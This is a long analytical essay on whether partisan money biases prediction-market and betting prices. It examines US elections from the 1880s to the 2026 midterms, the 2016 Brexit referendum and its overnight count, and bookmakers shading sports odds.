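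A simulation can show what follows from its assumptions and which of them matter most, but not whether real traders behave that way. The ordinary traders in this simulation have no bias on average, which amounts to assuming that the rest of the market is right. The model also leaves out fees, legal barriers and the possibility that a wrong price will attract new traders with more money. It can estimate how well a given amount of opposing money would keep a price from moving, but not how much would arrive.

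## How election prices have compared with results and other forecasts

Past elections offer a rough check on whether traders bet enough against partisans to correct prices. If supporters of one side had regularly inflated its prices and nobody had corrected them, betting consistently on the other side would have made money. Prices should also have been less accurate than forecasts from statistical models, which have no bettors to distort them.

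### Prices since the 1880s

In 2026, the economist Eric Zitzewitz tested prediction-market returns from 1880 to 2025 for partisan bias. According to Crane and Strumpf, he found no evidence that traders overpaid for either left-leaning or right-leaning candidates. Overpaying would have lowered returns. For example, if $1 contracts on right-leaning candidates had cost an average of 50 cents and those candidates had won 47% of the time, someone who bought one on each candidate would have lost 6% of her stake.

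That counts against a permanent bias toward one party, though errors in opposite directions could still cancel out in the average. Traders may also overpay for particular people. Johnson thinks prices run highest for candidates with energetic online followings, such as Donald Trump, Andrew Yang and Vivek Ramaswamy. Because Yang ran as a Democrat and Ramaswamy as a Republican, comparing left with right could easily miss overpricing of both. Zitzewitz's data do not identify traders, so he could not check whether prices erred toward the side with more partisan money.

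The oldest prices come from New York, where people bet openly on elections from the 1880s to the 1940s. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf collected the odds for the 15 presidential elections from 1884 to 1940. They found that the betting predicted nearly all the winners and did better than the informal straw polls of the time.

The bettors were not representative of the electorate. Crane and Strumpf found 1900 census records for 80 people whom newspapers had named as betting on that year's election. All were men, and 44% were bankers or brokers, compared with 0.6% of the city's men. Most financiers wanted William McKinley, who defended the gold standard, to beat William Jennings Bryan, who had attacked it. McKinley won, and the betting would have looked just as accurate if his backers had pushed his price ten points too high.

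### 2016, 2020 and 2022

On the eve of the 2016 election, Trump's contract on PredictIt cost 22 cents. Among poll-based forecasts, FiveThirtyEight gave him a 29% chance, the New York Times 15% and the Huffington Post 2%. Partisan betting may have lowered PredictIt's price a little, since registered Democrats outnumbered registered Republicans by about three to one among its traders in that market. But two of the three statistical models, which involve no betting, put Trump's chances even lower. Polls understated his support in a few Midwestern states, which is enough to explain why both the market and the models favoured Hillary Clinton.

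Harry Crane and his co-author Vinson examined whether a bettor who trusted FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecasts could have made money on PredictIt. The bettor would have profited only on near-certain outcomes, which PredictIt's fees and stake limits kept underpriced. PredictIt's prices were the better forecast in contests where the result was in doubt. In the weeks after the vote, however, contracts on Trump winning states he had already lost still sold for around 10 cents on PredictIt. Prices that were reasonable before an election can be wrong afterwards if the people still betting are mostly those who refuse to accept the result.

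Markets did worse in the 2022 midterms. Johnson cites a ranking by the blog First Sigma based on a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Metaculus, where forecasters stake no money, came first and FiveThirtyEight second. Manifold, Polymarket, PredictIt and Election Betting Odds, a site that combines prices from several exchanges, all scored lower. Johnson calls this embarrassing because traders could have copied FiveThirtyEight's published odds.

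The ranking does not show four separate failures, because Manifold's users bet play money and Election Betting Odds repeats the errors of the exchanges it draws on. It also depends on which of the three published versions of FiveThirtyEight's model is used, since one would have beaten Metaculus. But bad polls cannot explain why markets did worse than a model built on those polls. Traders had made the Republicans stronger favourites to win the Senate than FiveThirtyEight had, and the Democrats kept it. Some of those traders may have been partisans, and others may have expected polls to understate Republicans again, as they had in 2016 and 2020.

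### The 2024 scores

Through the autumn of 2024, markets put Trump's chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the leading poll-based models did, and critics blamed the gap on the bettors' politics. Crane and Strumpf scored both kinds of forecast every day from 7 October to the election, using the Brier score (lower is better). The forecaster Nate Silver, who produces the Silver Bulletin model, was also a paid adviser to Polymarket.

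| Forecaster | National race | Seven battleground states | Nineteen Senate races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 |
| Betfair | 0.176 | 0.191 | – |
| British bookmakers | 0.179 | 0.195 | – |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 |

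Every market beat every model in the national race, but that column covers only one result. Polymarket gave Donald Trump an average probability of 59.5%, which produces a score of about (1 − 0.595)², or 0.164, close to the figure in the table. Had Kamala Harris won, the same forecasts would have scored about 0.35 for Polymarket, 0.33 for Kalshi, 0.28 for PredictIt and 0.25 for the models, reversing the order.

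The battleground column has a similar problem, because Trump won all seven states. However, the markets were not confident in him everywhere. Kalshi's score of 0.281 in Michigan corresponds to a Trump chance of about 47%, so its traders narrowly expected him to lose there. The Economist's score of 0.334 corresponds to about 42%.

The Senate races are a better test for partisan tilt because both parties won some of them. If traders had overpriced Republicans everywhere, their prices would have been less accurate in states such as Michigan and Wisconsin, where Democrats won the Senate seats. Kalshi and Polymarket still beat FiveThirtyEight, but only by 0.004. The markets' clear advantage in 2024 was therefore in contests that Trump won.

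PredictIt scored worse than the other markets nationally because its average price for Trump was only 53%. Its $850 limit could explain the low price, if it kept out well-informed traders with more to stake. In the few other contests that PredictIt covered, its scores were only slightly worse than Kalshi's (0.193 against 0.182 in Georgia and Wisconsin, and 0.119 against 0.117 in two Senate races). PredictIt ranked first when Clinton and Huang counted correct favourites, regardless of how high their prices were.

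One episode suggests that traders did more than copy the models and add a few points for Trump. After the Democratic convention in August, Silver Bulletin's estimate of Trump's chance of winning rose for two weeks and then fell back, but no market price did the same. Silver had programmed the model to adjust for a temporary rise in Harris's polls after the convention. The rise never came, so the adjustment lowered her forecast even though her polls were flat.

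### Would a believer in the models have made money?

Crane and Strumpf also asked whether the models contained information that Kalshi's prices lacked. They imagined a trader who trusts one model completely. Each day, in each contest, she compares the model's probability for each side with Kalshi's price and buys one contract on whichever side is priced below that probability. If the model gives Trump a 50% chance and his contract costs 57 cents, she buys a Harris contract for 43 cents. The table shows her total profit or loss per dollar staked, before fees.

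| Forecaster she trusts | National race | Battleground states | Senate races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | +73¢ | +49¢ | +5¢ |
| Betfair | +51¢ | −36¢ | – |
| British bookmakers | +33¢ | −45¢ | −20¢ (seven races) |
| PredictIt | −85¢ | −38¢ (two states) | +2¢ (two races) |
| Silver Bulletin | −92¢ | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | −92¢ | −83¢ | +5¢ |
| The Economist | −100¢ | −50¢ | −7¢ |

This test has an advantage over the Brier score, on which a forecaster can do well by copying the market. Someone who trades on the forecasts makes money only if they differ from the market price and turn out to be right.

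The national returns also depend on a single result, so they are weaker evidence against the models than they look. The Economist's figure for Trump was below Kalshi's every day, so a bettor who trusted it would have bet on Harris every day and lost everything. If Harris had won, the same bettor would have made about $1.33 on each dollar. Even if The Economist was right that the race was even, the bettor had a 50% chance of losing the whole stake.

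The rule also makes her trade on even the smallest disagreement. A trader who trusted Betfair's prices made money on the national race and lost it in the battleground states, although Trump won both. Betfair's price for Trump was usually slightly higher than Kalshi's nationally and slightly lower in the states, so she usually bet on him nationally and against him in the states. When Crane and Strumpf made her stake proportional to the disagreement, the signs and rankings of the profits stayed the same.

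In the Senate races, trading on Kalshi using forecasts from FiveThirtyEight's and The Economist's models returned close to zero. The models and Kalshi's prices were about equally accurate there. The models clearly outperformed the market only in thinly traded House districts.

When partisan money tilts a price toward the eventual winner, the tilt looks like skill. If supporters had pushed Trump's price from a correct 50 cents to 57, the market would have done better on both the Brier score and the profitability test because of the error. The 2024 results refute the claim that partisan bettors made the markets do worse than the models that year, but they can't establish that the extra seven points reflected information.

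### Upsets in 2026

In Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor on 11 August 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both gave the progressive Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning, but she lost to David Crowley by less than half a percentage point, according to *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Kalshi's founders replied that a 5% chance is not zero, and Polymarket deleted a post that had advertised her chances as 96%.

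The polls explain this miss well. Talking Points Memo's *‘Prediction’ Markets Get Trounced in Hong’s Defeat* (2026) pointed out that every recent poll had Hong at least 20 points ahead. Even a poll from Crowley's own camp had her ahead by 19. If polls of primaries miss the final margin with a standard deviation of 12 points, a figure assumed here, a 22-point lead implies a 97% chance of winning. A trader with no preference between the candidates could reasonably have paid 95 cents for a Hong contract.

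Prediction-market traders do not always follow the polls. In the Texas Democratic Senate primary, polls had Jasmine Crockett ahead of James Talarico for nearly the whole campaign. Traders put her chances below 40% within a week of her entering the race and kept them there for much of the race, and Talarico won. But the markets were wrong about the Republican primary, according to Lovinger (2026) in *Prediction Markets Picked Texas Democratic Primary Winner But Missed on GOP Race*.

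Partisan betting is a more plausible explanation for the prices in two other primaries. In May, Kalshi gave the Kentucky congressman Thomas Massie about a 75% chance of winning his Republican primary, and he lost to a challenger backed by Trump. Spencer Pratt had a similar price in Los Angeles in June and also lost. Both resemble the candidates Johnson has in mind, with devoted followings well beyond the places where they were running. However, people remember these prices because the candidates lost. Zohran Mamdani also had such a following, and he won. Contracts naming him drew more than a quarter of all US election trading on the two exchanges in 2025, according to *Midterm trading reached $2.7 billion on Kalshi and Polymarket, Pew finds* (2026). A fair test of Johnson's idea would list the candidates with large followings before the votes and then check whether they won less often than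 their prices implied.

Upsets abroad raise the same selection problem. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal article, published shortly before the midterms, that grouped Wisconsin with elections in Brazil and Serbia, where candidates with prices as high as 90% had also lost. Three such defeats would be very unlikely in only three elections, but if traders priced 30 favourites at 90% during the year, about three should have lost even if the prices were accurate.

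The phrase "as high as" also makes the misses look worse than they were, because prices move during a campaign and quoting each loser's highest price exaggerates the error. Suppose a contract starts at 50 cents and its price is always fair. It has a 56% chance of reaching 90 cents at some point, and if it does, it has a 10% chance of losing. So even with no mispricing, about one in nine losing contracts would have reached 90 cents.

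In Brazil, investors outside the prediction markets seem to have made the same mistake. A headline carried on Political Wire's *Prediction Markets’ Credibility ‘On the Line’ in Midterms* (2026) reported that Brazilian markets crashed after Lula's surprise win. If his victory caused the crash, investors had expected him to lose, and they had far more money at stake than people betting on the election. That suggests both groups had bad information, although investors who disliked Lula may also have engaged in wishful thinking. For Serbia, the price and the result alone don't show whether the error came from partisan bettors or bad polls.

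### The November midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, as prediction markets had forecast. Radde (2026) reports in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* that trading on the midterms reached $2.7 billion on Kalshi and Polymarket, compared with $8.5 billion for the 2024 elections.

A New York Times analysis, reported in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that for most of the campaign, markets did no better than forecasts built on polls and other indicators. They did better as election day approached and the polls went out of date. In *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026), G. Elliott Morris adds that markets overtook his own forecasting model only in the final days, and only on individual races. His model came out well in the analysis, and his account emphasizes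 its successes.

Markets gained on the models at the end of the 2026 campaign, which fits poorly with the theory that casual bettors make prices less accurate. On Kalshi in 2024, the last five days of the campaign supplied 63% of the money spent on election contracts in the month before the vote. If money arrived in a similar pattern in 2026, and much of it came from partisans, markets should have become less accurate relative to the models in those days. Stale polls may hide some of the partisan effect, since traders can react to news within minutes while a model isn't updated until the next survey. But any partisan distortion in those last days was smaller than the advantage of being up to date.

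The most prominent miss was in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat. Late on election day, both exchanges still gave her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, a 70% chance, according to Reuters' *Democrat Andrews’ South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds* (2026). Shared bad information explains this miss less well than the one in Wisconsin. On Point Politics' *2026 midterm election forecast* (2026) had shown Andrews ahead by 1.6 points nine days earlier, but traders who saw such figures evidently did not trust them.

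They had some reason not to, since Trump had carried the state by 18 points two years before and neither party had thought the race competitive until the last few weeks. The price may also have underreacted to news, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model. Either Republican loyalty or a fair assessment of an uncertain race would have produced the same price. Distinguishing between these explanations would require records of who was buying Graham contracts.

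Most of the other prominent Senate races went as the prices implied, including Democratic gains in Texas and Ohio. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) judged the markets broadly right. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, found that they had largely outperformed late polls at identifying the winners of several key races.

Kalshi and Polymarket each announced that the market favourite had won in 98% of races. Most of those races were never in doubt. Around 270 members of the House won by more than 15 points, and only about 70 won by 5 points or less, according to R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026). The 98% figure also included districts won by more than 50 points.

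R Street cites a more useful breakdown by the Reason Foundation, in which Kalshi's favourites won 99% of the 344 races with no public polls and 89% of the 210 with some. Pollsters tend to survey races whose outcome is uncertain, so the polled races are a rough stand-in for the competitive ones. Across all 554 races, the favourites won about 95%, slightly below the figure Kalshi advertised.

Even the 89% success rate for favourites in the polled races is hard to judge without their prices. If those favourites cost an average of 89 cents, the prices were accurate on average. If the average was 80 cents, traders had underpriced favourites and overpriced underdogs, and a higher success rate would have meant worse calibration.

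### Many races, few tests

The midterms offered hundreds of races but far fewer independent tests, because one polling error can affect many races at once. Just before the vote, Morris calculated that Democrats would win 54 Senate seats if the polls erred as they had in 2018 and 2022, but 50 if they erred as in recent presidential years (quoted in Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts*, 2026). Morris and Marriner (2026) explained in *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats* that Democrats led in seven Republican-held seats, but that four of those leads were small enough for one familiar polling error to erase.

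Suppose a market prices the Democrat at 70% in each of those four races. If the races were independent, the chance of Democrats losing all four would be 0.3⁴, or under 1%. If one shared polling error decides them all, the chance is 30%. The market's Brier score for the group will then be either 0.09 or 0.49, and the four results together provide only one independent piece of evidence about its accuracy.

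Real races fall somewhere between these extremes. If forecasting errors have a correlation of 0.2, the 19 Senate races of 2024 count as about four independent races under the formula from Grimmer and colleagues. Errors in the seven battleground states were probably more closely correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, those states would count as 1.2 independent races.

Repeating a forecast daily adds even less evidence. Morris gave Democrats a better chance than Kalshi's prices did in both the House and the Senate on all 95 days from 1 August to the election. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) presents this as beating Kalshi every day. But Democrats won both chambers, so any forecaster who was consistently more optimistic about them than Kalshi's traders was bound to beat Kalshi on all 95 days, and would have lost on all 95 if Republicans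 had kept both.

### Have recent markets leaned Republican?

In 2022, 2024 and 2026, market prices were more favourable to Republicans than some of the best-known poll-based models. Silver's model was more favourable to Democrats than the markets were in both of the last two elections. In September 2026, Yglesias (2026) noted in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?* that traders were perhaps slightly less optimistic about Democrats than Silver, and argued that markets added little to the polls. From late May to the election, Morris's model gave Democrats an average 57% chance of winning the Senate, compared with 52% on Polymarket and 51% on Kalshi. For the House, the averages were 89%, 87% and 84%.

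The wait for payout explains part of the House gap. It averaged about 80 days over that period. If traders required a 10% yearly return, a contract with an 89% chance of paying could have stayed at 87 cents, because buying it would not have earned them more than that return. This explains Polymarket's price, but less than half of Kalshi's shortfall and only about one point of the Senate gap.

The rest could be partisan money, but the markets' odds were within the range of other forecasts. On election day, the markets gave Democrats about a 76% chance in the Senate, compared with 82% from Silver, 79% from Morris and about even odds from The Economist. Judged against The Economist's model, the markets would appear to lean Democratic.

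Traders also had a plausible reason to lean Republican, since polls had understated Trump's support each time he ran. That reason is weaker in midterms, when he is not on the ballot. Morris calculated that polling errors like those of 2018 and 2022 would not have erased any of the seven Democratic leads. Traders who expected a presidential-year error in 2026 may have drawn the wrong lesson from past polls, a mistake that doesn't require supporting either party.

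## The Brexit referendum of 2016

On 23 June 2016, the United Kingdom voted by 52% to 48% to leave the European Union, although bookmakers had made Remain the favourite since February. Traders in this referendum also had to decide how far to trust the polls.

People who cite Brexit as a failure of betting markets often conflate the complaint that the odds before the vote understated the chance of a Leave win with the complaint that traders took hours after the count began to accept that Leave was winning. Partisan betting could have caused both problems, but each needs its own evidence.

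### Was Leave too cheap before the vote?

Leave's price fell sharply in the last two days. On 22 June the bookmaker Ladbrokes gave Leave a 24% chance, according to City A.M.'s *EU referendum*. Betfair's price implied about 14% on the morning of the vote, according to IBTimes UK's *EU referendum*, and about 10% shortly after voting closed at 10 p.m., according to the Cambridge economist Tom Auld.

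The polls were much closer than that. Auld and Linton (2017), in *The behaviour of betting and currency markets on the night of the EU referendum*, list eleven results from the final week, ranging from a 2-point Leave lead to a 10-point Remain lead. A YouGov poll taken on referendum day and published minutes after voting closed had Leave on 48.4%.

Past polling errors give a rough estimate of what a trader who relied on that poll should have paid. In the six general elections before the referendum, polls from the final week typically missed the Conservative share by about 2.7 points. If YouGov's likely error followed a bell curve with that typical size, Leave had a 27% chance. Pollsters had far less practice with referendums, so Auld and Linton assumed a typical error of 5 points, which raises the chance to 37%. The typical error would have to be only 1.3 points to justify 10%.

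Traders could also have arrived at a 10% chance of Leave by expecting a slightly larger Remain lead than YouGov found. With a typical error of 2.7 points, an expected Leave share of 46.6% gives that probability. Many professionals expected late movement toward Remain. YouGov's Joe Twyman said on television that night that voters had swung to the status quo on polling day, as they had in past votes. Nigel Farage, the best-known Leave campaigner, told Sky News that Remain would probably "edge it". The price looks too low, but a shift of less than two points in the expected vote would account for it.

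### Most bets on Leave, most money on Remain

Bookmakers' reports seem to be direct evidence that the money was lopsided. City A.M. reported that at William Hill, 69% of individual bets were on Leave, but 66% of the money was on Remain. The average Remain bet was therefore more than four times as large as the average Leave bet. The Independent's *EU Referendum* (2016) reported a similar split across the industry, with three-quarters of about £40 million on Remain but far more individual bets on Leave.

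Betting odds depend on the amount of money staked, not the number of bets. Ladbrokes said in a statement quoted in Business Insider's *BREXIT BETTING* (2016), "One £10,000 bet counts the same as 10,000 £1 bets." According to City A.M., 78% of bets at Ladbrokes in one week of the campaign were on Leave, but the bookmaker moved its Leave odds only from 4/1 to 7/2, raising the implied probability from 20% to 22%. In earlier weeks as many as nine in ten bettors there had backed Remain, so the number of bets was not a steady guide to the result either.

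Any betting market where Remain is a strong favourite will have most of its money on Remain, whatever the bettors' motives. On an exchange, if a £1 contract on Leave costs 24p, the Leave backer puts up 24p and the Remain backer puts up the other 76p, so 76% of the money is on Remain. The larger sum on Remain therefore does not show that rich Remain supporters outbid ordinary Leave supporters.

Bookmakers do not match bets in this way, but they try to avoid large losses on either result, which has a similar effect. On the eve of the vote, Ladbrokes offered odds of 1/4 on Remain and 3/1 on Leave. A bookmaker that took £75 on Remain and £25 on Leave at those odds would pay out £93.75 if Remain won and £100 if Leave won. A balanced book would therefore have roughly three-quarters of the money on Remain.

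The number of bets is also ambiguous because these bettors, like Kalshi's one-trade users in 2024, may have been supporting their own side or attracted by a small stake with a large payout.

### Wealthy supporters or a shared belief?

Matthew Shaddick, who ran political betting at Ladbrokes, suggested to The Independent that wealthy Remain supporters had skewed the odds. He said that the most affluent people generally supported Remain, that bettors engage in a great deal of wishful thinking, and that there may not have been enough "dispassionate investors" to correct the bias. He saw no evidence of deliberate manipulation.

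If large bets by rich supporters caused the low price, forecasts that rich supporters could not influence should have given Leave a higher chance. The table includes two such forecasts, one from PredictIt (as reported by Egypt Independent) and one from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment project, whose forecasters stake no money.

| Forecast | Chance of Leave | Could a rich supporter move it with a large bet? |
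|---|---|---|
| Ladbrokes, 22 June | 24% | Yes |
| Betfair, morning of 23 June | 14% | Yes |
| Betfair, just after voting closed | about 10% | Yes |
| PredictIt, as voting closed | 16% | No, because of its $850 limit |
| Good Judgment, before the results | 25% | No |

PredictIt's customers were mostly Americans who had no vote in the referendum and could not bet much, but they still gave Leave only a 16% chance on the night. By this comparison, large British bets lowered Betfair's price for Leave by at most about six points. The comparison is imperfect because PredictIt's traders could see Betfair's price and may have copied it.

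Partisan bettors would also have needed a large share of the money to distort the price this much. If prices equal the wealth-weighted average belief and the fair price of Leave was 27p, bettors certain of a Remain win would have needed 63% of the money in the market to bring the price down to 10p. At that share, the low price would reflect a mistake by most of the market rather than distortion by a partisan minority.

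Currency traders made the same mistake. They expected the pound to fall if Leave won, so their confidence in Remain kept it high. It rose above $1.50 at 10:52 p.m., its highest level in six months, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Brexit Short*, and fell to a low of $1.32 at 5:28 a.m. Few people buy sterling futures to express support for the European Union. Futures trades between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. had a face value of about $5.5 billion, more than 70 times the £51 million that Auld and Linton counted on Betfair.

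This makes loyalty betting unlikely to have caused the whole error, but it does not rule out wishful thinking, because affluent currency traders may have wanted Remain to win as much as affluent bettors did. The two markets were also not independent. A fund manager quoted by International Adviser said the bookmakers' odds had "made it easier for investors to believe in a Remain vote".

*Why political betting markets are failing* (Gelman and Rothschild, Slate, 2016) offers an explanation that does not depend on partisan traders. Polls had failed in recent British votes, while betting odds had a good reputation. So a trader who saw a new poll with Leave ahead checked the market, found Leave at 25%, and decided that 25% was about right. If enough traders do this, the price barely responds to news. *Of polls and prediction markets* (Gelman, 2016) adds that this is most likely when people distrust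 the direct evidence, as they distrusted the polls in 2016.

Gelman and Rothschild's account fits the last week of the campaign, when Leave's price stayed near 25% while the polls moved. It doesn't explain why the price then fell to 14% and 10%. Large bets on Remain might explain the fall, since a Ladbrokes spokesman said they arrived all through polling day. New information might also explain it, including a Populus poll published that day with Remain 10 points ahead.

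Some wealthy traders had better information and bet on Leave. Bloomberg Businessweek found that at least a dozen hedge funds bought private exit polls, one of which correctly pointed to a Leave win. Brevan Howard, which had bought exit-poll data, made $160 million on 24 June. Betfair was far too small to yield such profits, since its customers wagered only £128 million in total on the referendum. Funds that traded currencies instead had good reason to keep their information private until they had finished selling pounds. Crispin Odey, a major donor to the Leave side, ran a firm that made about $300 million, so at least one wealthy partisan bet on the correct outcome.

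### How quickly should traders have known?

After voting closed, traders no longer had to guess how people would vote. The 382 voting areas announced their results one at a time over several hours, and little else that night could have moved the price. Auld and Linton built a model to estimate what a careful observer should have believed after each announcement.

1. **Set an expected Leave share for each area.** On 7 June the political scientist Chris Hanretty had published estimates for 378 areas, based on survey and population data. Auld and Linton shifted them all by the same amount so that they matched YouGov's national figure of 48.4%.
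2. **Decide how uncertain the national figure is.** They used a standard deviation of 5 points.
3. **Decide how much one area's surprise says about the others.** An area can differ from its forecast because the national forecast was wrong or because of something local. The correlation ρ between areas is the share of the variance that comes from the national error. In past general elections the national error was typically 2.66 points and the local error 4.18, so ρ = 2.66² / (2.66² + 4.18²) = 0.29.
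4. **Update every remaining area when a result arrives.** If Leave does better than expected in the first areas, the model raises its expected share everywhere else. It treats turnout in a similar way.
5. **Simulate the rest of the count.** The proportion of simulations in which Leave passes 50% nationally is the implied probability of a Leave win.

A simplified version of step 4 shows why ρ matters so much. If all areas are the same size and equally uncertain, and m of them have reported, the expected surprise in the remaining areas is the average surprise so far multiplied by

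mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

By 1:17 a.m. ten areas had reported, and Leave had beaten expectations by an average of 3.2 points. If ρ is 0.29, the multiplier is 0.8, so the expected national Leave share rises by 2.6 points to about 51%. If ρ is 0.01, the multiplier is 0.09, and Remain is still ahead.

Leave's probability reached 95% at 1:45 a.m. in three versions of the model and at 1:32 in a fourth, which allowed for more extreme errors. The BBC did not project a Leave win until 4:40.

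### The arbitrage that wasn't there

When a journal published the study in 2019, a University of Cambridge press release said that the model would have predicted the result from about 1:30 a.m., while betting prices reflected it at about 3 a.m. and the value of sterling at about 4 a.m. For about an hour, a trader could supposedly have earned up to 7% by trading the betting market against the currency market.

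Suppose the pound will be worth $1.35 if Leave wins and $1.50 if Remain wins. Betfair prices Remain at 10%, so the pound should be worth $1.365, but it still trades at $1.455. A trader sells pounds at that price and, for each one, spends 1.5 cents on a bet that pays 15 cents if Remain wins. If Leave wins, she gains 10.5 cents on the pound and loses the 1.5 cents she bet, for a profit of 9 cents. If Remain wins, she loses 4.5 cents on the pound and gains 13.5 cents on the bet, which is also a profit of 9 cents.

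Betfair's small size would have been one obstacle to traders taking this profit. A trader selling £100 million of sterling would have needed bets paying $15 million, about a fifth of everything Betfair matched that night. The trader also could not have known in advance what the pound would be worth after each result. Auld and Linton took those two values from prices at the start and end of the night, though banks had made similar forecasts beforehand.

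But the main reason is that the opportunity to profit from trading between the two markets probably never existed. Auld and Linton published a correction in 2023. The Betfair times in their original analysis were an hour early, which accounted for the betting market's entire apparent lead. In a later summary, Auld describes both markets as about three hours slow and no longer mentions a profit from trading between them.

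The correction removes the evidence that bettors anticipated the result before City traders did. It also makes partisan betting a less likely cause of the delay, because whatever slowed Betfair seems to have slowed the currency market by about as much.

### Is the model wise after the event?

Auld and Linton built their model after the surprise result, so they could have chosen assumptions that made it look predictable. To guard against this, they used area forecasts and polls that traders could have seen on the night, and estimated ρ from earlier elections. They also varied the assumptions.

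| Assumptions | Leave reaches 95% |
|---|---|
| Main version | 1:45 a.m. |
| Correlation between areas cut from 0.29 to 0.18 | 2:05 a.m. |
| Leave's starting chance set to 25%, a market estimate | 1:15 a.m. |

The last row shows the model starting with Leave at 25%, to check whether the main version gets a head start by starting at about 37%, well above the market. To start at 25%, the model has to assume that the national forecast is more reliable, so the simulations settle on a winner sooner once that forecast proves wrong.

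Auld found that ρ had to be between zero and 0.01 to reproduce the markets' slow response. Traders would have had to believe that a surprise in one area was almost no help in predicting results in the rest of the country, which is implausible for anyone who follows elections.

Varying ρ does not address another weakness of the model, which gives every pair of areas the same correlation even though results in neighbouring areas tend to deviate from expectations in the same direction. Newcastle and Sunderland, two of the first areas to report, are both in north-east England, so a cautious trader could have wondered whether Leave was beating expectations only there. That was a fair reason to hesitate at 12:30, but it had become a poor one by 2:05, when 34 areas had reported.

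Traders reacted quickly to the early results but took hours to adjust fully. Sunderland voted 61% for Leave, when models had predicted about 53%, and within a minute the pound had dropped to $1.43. That price implied a Leave chance of about 45%, by Auld and Linton's conversion.

It was feasible to build such a model at the time. The polling firm Populus built one for a financial client to use as results arrived, and the polling expert John Curtice helped another firm build one for the hedge fund Rokos, which made more than $100 million in a day.

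Wu, Wheatley and Sornette (2017) had earlier reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *The British Pound on Brexit night*. They fitted a straight line relating the results announced so far to the forecasts for those areas, and used it to predict the results in the remaining areas. They found that the outcome was predictable with high confidence after about 20 of the 382 results.

Auld and Linton objected that 20 results are too few for this method to measure its own uncertainty reliably. They also found an error in the published formula, which treated mistakes in the line's slope and height as unrelated when they almost exactly offset each other. That error would have overstated the uncertainty, so it could not have caused the method to call the result too early. In the final version of their article, Wu, Wheatley and Sornette replied that the error was a misprint and that their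 code had been correct. Auld maintains that the result should already be known by the time enough areas have reported for the method to be reliable. The two sides disagree about how early an observer could have been confident of the result, but they agree that sterling was slow to react.

Wu and colleagues attribute the delay to the novelty of the vote and to a "political bubble", in which people sought out evidence for Remain and copied one another. They found that the price of the Mexican peso tracked their model more closely on the night of Trump's victory in November 2016. If traders were slow to accept any result they disliked, the peso should probably have lagged too, though nobody measured which result those traders wanted.

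### What one referendum can show

The Leave victory is modest evidence that Betfair's price for Leave was too low. The model's starting estimate was 37% and Betfair's was 10%, so the result was 3.7 times as likely under the model. A reader who had thought the two equally credible should afterwards be 79% sure that the model was closer. However, Émile Servan-Schreiber noted in a post quoted by Decision Science News that the result slightly improved one prediction market's overall calibration.

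The slow response during the count is stronger evidence of a mistake, because traders had dozens of results to learn from. But it is weak evidence of partisan betting, because supporters who refused to believe bad news would have slowed the price, and so would neutral traders who had spent months hearing that Remain would win.

A test for partisan betting on Brexit could easily have picked the wrong side as overpriced, because more people bet on Leave but more money was bet on Remain. A researcher who counted bettors before the vote would have predicted that Leave was overpriced. Remain was overpriced, as a count of the money would have predicted, but at those odds most of the money was bound to be on Remain anyway. To attribute the mispricing to Remain supporters, a researcher would need to know how the people who placed the large bets had voted, and whether they would have bet the same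 way on a contest they did not care about.

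## Championship games and bets on a favourite team

Britain held the Brexit referendum only once, so nobody could check whether the same bettors would have made the same mistake in a contest they cared less about. Sport allows such comparisons because it has devoted supporters, surges of casual money and thousands of results a year. *Decentralized Prediction Markets and Sports Books* (2023) puts the amount wagered on that year's Super Bowl, the National Football League (NFL) championship game, at $16 billion.

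Television coverage helps to attract casual bettors. In *Consumption Benefits and Gambling*, Humphreys, Paul and Weinbach (2010) counted the bets that three online bookmakers took on American college basketball games in one season. The number depended on television coverage, the quality of the teams and how close people expected the game to be. They concluded that many people bet because it makes a game more enjoyable. A supporter might bet on a candidate for the same reason.

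Most research on loyal sports bettors uses bookmakers' odds, however, and a bookmaker can respond to one-sided money in ways that an exchange cannot.

### Why a bookmaker might shade the odds

One-sided buying raises the price on an exchange, but a bookmaker can leave its odds unchanged even when most of the money is on one team, because it sets the odds and takes the other side of every bet. In *The Profit-Bias Identity in Sports Betting*, Dmochowski (2026) recorded hourly odds and bets for Major League Baseball games at a large North American bookmaker. After the share of bets on the home team rose by one percentage point, the chance implied by the odds moved by no more than 0.01 percentage points.

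The economist Steven Levitt argued that bookmakers earn more by accepting lopsided bets than by balancing them. He made this argument in *How Do Markets Function?* (2002) and published a revised version as *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?* (2004).

Most bets on American football involve a point spread, a handicap that aims to give both sides an even chance. If the spread makes a team a 3-point favourite, a bet on that team pays only if it wins by more than 3. Bettors usually risk $110 to win $100, so they need to win 52.4% of their bets to break even. Levitt gives the bookmaker's expected profit per dollar bet as

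(2 + v)(f + p − 2pf) − 1

Here p is the chance that the favourite beats the spread, f is the share of the money on the favourite, and v is the bookmaker's commission, usually 0.10. If either p or f is 50%, the bookmaker's profit is 5%. But suppose bettors put 63% of their money on favourites, and the bookmaker sets spreads slightly too high, which economists call shading the odds, so that favourites beat them only 48% of the time. The profit rises to 6.1%. The bookmaker can't shade much further, because if favourites beat the spread less than 47.6% of the time, anyone can profit by always betting on the underdog.

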